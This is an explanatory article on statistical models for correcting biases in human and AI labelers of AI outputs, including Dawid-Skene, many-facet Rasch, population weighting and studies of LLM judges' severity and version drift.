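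The data alone can't show that labelers are usually right. The model would fit the example equally well if Ana were right 10% of the time and the others 30%, with every true answer reversed. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) rules out this reversed solution by requiring every labeler to do better than random guessing. Pullin and colleagues' software starts from a weaker assumption, roughly equivalent to having already seen each labeler label eight items and get 60% right.

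### When the majority is biased

Now suppose Ana picks the better answer 95% of the time, Ben and Cleo each pick the longer answer 95% of the time, and length is unrelated to quality. Ben and Cleo are then right half the time. They agree with each other on about 90% of comparisons, and each agrees with Ana on 50%.

| Labeler | True accuracy | Dawid-Skene estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95% | 50% |
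| Ben | 50% | 95% |
| Cleo | 50% | 95% |

The model treats Ana's labels as guesses and gives them no weight. Its labels are right 50% of the time, compared with 54% for a majority vote, where Ana's label decides the cases on which Ben and Cleo disagree.

The model corrects some biases that all the labelers share. Suppose three labelers each miss 30% of harmful outputs and never flag harmless ones. If their misses are random and independent, majority vote misses 22% of the harmful outputs. The model can learn from the pattern of flags that even a single flag is reliable, and so miss only the 3% that nobody flagged. But if all three miss the same 30%, perhaps because those outputs are politely worded, nothing in the labels distinguishes them from harmless outputs.

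The standard model assumes that labelers' mistakes are independent once the true answer is known. Difficult items violate this assumption, because many labelers get the same ones wrong. Han and colleagues tested the model on dentists' readings of X-rays and on judgments about whether one sentence implies another. Both times, the standard model failed to reproduce the patterns in the data, and only versions that allowed for item difficulty did.

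The Dawid-Skene model can also do worse than majority vote when workers know different types of item, because it doesn't let a worker's accuracy depend on the type of item. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) gives an example where one group of workers knows only one type and a second group knows only the other.

AI judges share many mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority choice of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 items, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.391. The design effect formula then gives

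9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes

All nine models on the panel were wrong on the same 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Across four datasets, the Dawid-Skene model and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved, even when the methods could use the correct answers. Those answers were decided by a majority of people, so some of the models' shared errors may be mistakes in the human labels.

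The practical remedy is to test Ana, Ben and Cleo on gold items, whose answers are based on outside evidence. On 40 gold items balanced for length, Ana will get about 38 right and Ben and Cleo about 20 each. The company can then use these scores to set the error rates in the model instead of letting the model infer them from agreement. For AI judges, *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that using a limited number of true labels to calibrate the whole panel usually worked better than using them to drop the weakest judges. Gold items can show which raters to trust, but the model still can't recover the correct label for other items that everyone gets wrong in the same way.

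### Separating severity from quality

Companies also use numerical ratings, for example to compare finished models. Test scorers correct these with the many-facet Rasch model. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, write it as

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − ρ_j − τ_jk

The left side is the log-odds that rater j gives output n a score of k rather than k − 1 on criterion i. θ_n is the output's quality, δ_i is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, and ρ_j is the rater's severity. τ_jk describes how readily this rater moves from one score to the next, so the model can account for raters who avoid the ends of the scale.

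Suppose an output has a quality of 1.5, the criterion has a difficulty of 0.5 and the threshold τ is zero. A lenient rater (severity −0.5) gives the higher of the two scores 82% of the time, and a severe rater (severity 1) gives it 50%. The model estimates the difference in severity from all their ratings and removes its effect from the output's score.

This works only if raters overlap in which models they score. If seven people rate only model X and eight others rate only model Y, you could add one point to the estimated quality of all X's outputs and one point to the estimated severity of all its raters, and the statistical model would fit the scores exactly as well. Some raters must score outputs from both models, or the two groups must be linked indirectly through other raters. Randomly assigning raters to the two models would also make the groups' average severity comparable, apart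 from chance differences.

Even with full overlap, adding one point to every output's quality and every rater's severity leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Analysts therefore fix a zero point, often by setting the raters' average severity to zero. If all 15 raters are too generous, the quality estimates will then be too high. To detect this, the company needs outputs whose correct scores come from outside the group. A shared preference for longer outputs also raises those outputs' estimated quality, as it does with paired comparisons.

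The standard model also assumes that raters are equally consistent and that each rater's severity stays the same. The *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* relaxes both assumptions by letting a rater's severity depend on whom they are rating and letting their ability to tell good from bad change gradually during a session, as it might with fatigue. These additions help describe individual raters, but a company still needs anchor items to detect drift in the whole group.

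### A second look at OpenAI's summaries

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the Rasch model to ratings that OpenAI collected for an early study of human feedback. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries of 639 news articles on coherence, factual accuracy, coverage and overall quality, using seven-point scales. The summaries came from 17 versions of AI models, from human writers, and from a method that copied an article's first three sentences.

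For the 371 summaries that at least two people had rated, weighted kappa ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for factual accuracy. The researchers attribute these low values to the large number of top scores, which makes chance agreement high. Most raters had severities near zero, but a few were consistently lenient or severe. Rater 10 was severe and also tended to stay in the middle of the scale.

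T5, a model trained on example summaries, had the highest average raw score. Another model trained on examples came second, and one trained with human feedback came third. After adjustment for differences between raters, two models trained with human feedback ranked above all the other models and the human-written summaries. Severe raters, including Rater 10, had scored one of these two.

The new ranking is less secure than it appears. The third-placed model had already moved up to second under a simpler statistical model with no rater terms, so rater severity doesn't explain the whole change. The researchers also fitted the version with rater terms separately for each source of summaries, because they couldn't estimate one that included source as a factor. Separate fits have separate zero points, so comparing sources depends on aligning those points correctly. The adjustment is also easiest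 to justify when severity is a stable trait, but raters' estimated severity varied from one source to another, sometimes on small samples.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the results a proof of concept rather than a definitive analysis. They note that four criteria make a short scale and that the findings should be tested on a larger sample with more criteria. An independent measure of the summaries' quality would also help, because without one it is unclear which ranking is closer to the truth.

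### Weighting labelers to match a population

The previous two models try to remove differences between labelers. Survey researchers often do the opposite and keep people's answers as they are, but give more weight to groups with too few respondents. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, adapted this method to labeling. Each labeler in group s receives the weight

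w_s = P_s / S_s

where P_s is the group's share of the target population and S_s is its share of the labelers. The method, Population-Aligned Instance Replication, then copies labels from the underrepresented groups until the data match the population.

The researchers tested PAIR in a simulation based on the 3,000 tweets from their earlier experiment on screen design. They invented a population with equal numbers of two types of people, one less likely to flag a tweet as offensive and one more likely. The gap between each type and the average ranged from 5 to 30 percentage points. For a tweet that half the population would flag, a gap of 20 points gives these expected results:

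| Dataset | Labels from the less sensitive type | Labels from the more sensitive type | Expected share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| Unbalanced | 6 | 3 | 43% |
| More unbalanced | 9 | 3 | 40% |
| Adjusted with PAIR | 6 | 3, each counted twice | 50% |

Eckman and colleagues trained a small language model on each dataset. When trained on the unbalanced data, the model predicted probabilities that were further from the share of people who flagged each tweet than when trained on representative data, and the error grew with the gap between the two types. With the adjusted data, it did about as well as with representative data. A standard accuracy score hardly differed between datasets, because most yes-or-no answers stay the same when 50% becomes 43%. A company that checks only accuracy could miss the problem.

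For hate speech, which was much rarer, PAIR didn't help on the full set of tweets. The results were more promising on tweets people disagreed about.

The simulation tested the method under ideal conditions, since the only lasting difference between labelers was their type, and the researchers knew everyone's type. In a real project, researchers have to find out which traits affect the labels, get labelers to report those traits honestly, and find reliable population figures for the same traits. If they weight by age when the labels depend on politics, the bias may remain. Weighting also can't correct an error that every group makes. Copying labels doesn't add information either, so the 12 adjusted labels in the example carry about as much information as eight independent ones.

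### Which population?

Before using such weights, a company has to decide whom the labels should represent. In their 2026 course, Eckman and colleagues ask what the target population for labeling is. They also point out that projects with about three labels per item can't make each item's labelers representative. A project can still balance the labelers across the whole dataset.

The choice of population should depend on the question. People who send and receive such messages are a reasonable population for judging whether a reply sounds polite. Expertise matters more than representativeness when judging whether a medical answer is safe, though patients may still be the best judges of whether it is easy to understand.

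Offensive language is harder. Suppose a remark targets a group that makes up 2% of the population. If 90% of that group and 20% of everyone else find it offensive, about 21% of a perfectly representative sample will find it offensive. That is an accurate estimate of public opinion, but a company that wants to avoid insulting the targeted group needs the 90% figure for that group. Companies with users in many countries also have to choose whether to weight by population, by number of users, or separately for each country.

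A guideline should therefore specify the relevant population for each kind of judgment. Someone has to make that choice on ethical or commercial grounds, because the labels contain no information about whose opinion should count.

### Finding the source of disagreement

A company also needs to know whether to correct disagreement at all. Chew and colleagues propose testing whether labelers seem to be measuring one shared truth or applying different but stable standards. People first label items and explain their choices. Later they judge whether their own and others' labels make sense, without knowing who wrote them. The model is

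log-odds(accept) = average + labeler + judge + item + labeler–judge pair

Large differences between items suggest that some items confuse everyone, so the company should clarify the items or the instructions. Large differences between people, or between pairs of people, suggest that the company should keep the individual labels.

Chew and colleagues tried this on an existing dataset in which four people labeled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether one followed from, contradicted or was unrelated to the other. Two months later, the same four judged the labels and explanations.

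| Source of variation in acceptance | Variance |
|---|---|
| Judge | 1.16 |
| Item | 0.94 |
| Labeler–judge pair | 0.23 |
| Labeler | 0.02 |

The evidence is weaker than their conclusion that individual standards describe this task better than a single truth. Under their formal rule, individual standards should make the labeler and pair variances much larger than the item variance, but here they are much smaller. The largest difference between judges was in how readily they accepted labels, which could just mean that some were stricter than others. The estimates of how people differ are also very uncertain because they come from only four people.

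In other analyses of the same data, the link between ambiguity and error depended on how the researchers defined error. When they counted any departure from the consensus as an error, ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of error, though they had defined ambiguity partly by the pattern of labels. When they counted an error only if people later rejected their own label, ambiguous items had lower odds of error, and people often stood by readings that others didn't share.

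Chew and colleagues caution that two people may regularly agree because they share a shortcut or learned from the same examples, so a stable pattern doesn't show that both views are valid. A project can use the paper's model to decide where to look for problems, but it needs evidence from outside the labels to find out whether a consensus is wrong.

### AI models as raters

The same methods work on AI raters, and the experiments are easier because every model can score every item. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) asked nine language models ten questions about how hateful social media comments were. They used an existing dataset in which 11,143 people had labeled comments, so they could set the quality scale using human ratings and place the models on it.

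All nine models had lower severity than the median person. High scores mean "more hateful" here, so the models called comments hateful more readily. The researchers could see this shared tendency only because people had set the scale's zero point. If they had centered the scale on the models' own average severity, the group would have looked normal. The comparison shows how far the models are from the human standard they would replace, but it doesn't establish that people were right.

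Agreement was a poor indicator of other problems. On the question about violence, the models had an alpha of 0.758, but the five answer options didn't work as steps on a scale, because the threshold for moving up to a more extreme option was sometimes lower than the threshold for moving up to a milder one. Reversing the order of the questions made four of the nine models significantly less likely to give hateful ratings. Most models also applied different thresholds depending on which group a comment targeted. These results come from mostly English comments on one topic, with a single answer per model for each comment.

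*LLM Judges as Raters* fixed its hypotheses before collecting data, then tested 12 models on 977 Brazilian school essays, scored from 0 to 1,000, and on 1,400 English essays. On the Brazilian essays, the most lenient model scored 30 points above the human average and the most severe scored 189 points below it. All 12 still had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, because correlation ignores a constant difference. On the English essays, the gap between the most lenient and most severe model was 15–33% of the scale, while two trained people differed by about 1%.

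Replacing a model with a newer version also changed the scores:

| Change | Average shift on the 1,000-point scale |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 from one year to the next would think its students had become much worse. The models ran on a hosted service, so changes in the service's software may explain part of these shifts.

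Two of the study's predictions failed. The first was that updates would change severity without changing agreement with people, but agreement changed in four of the five cases. The second was that adjusting for severity would change which models agree best with people. The study found no good evidence of this, although its test could have detected only large changes.

Asking a model to score an essay several times made its score more stable but not more accurate. Correcting each model's average with 100 human-scored anchor essays helped more, reducing the typical error from 191 to 160 points. With a pass mark of 600, one model that scored too low had wrongly failed 56% of all essays. After the correction, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of its decisions still differed from the human ones. A constant correction can't fix a model that scores some essays too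 low and others too high.

Rescoring 20 essays under both versions was enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift took about 100 essays. A company needs only the old version's scores to find out that a new version scores differently, but it needs human scores for the same essays to decide which version is closer to the right standard. Human scores are only as reliable as the people who gave them, and the Brazilian scores came from essay-correction websites that didn't record who did the marking.
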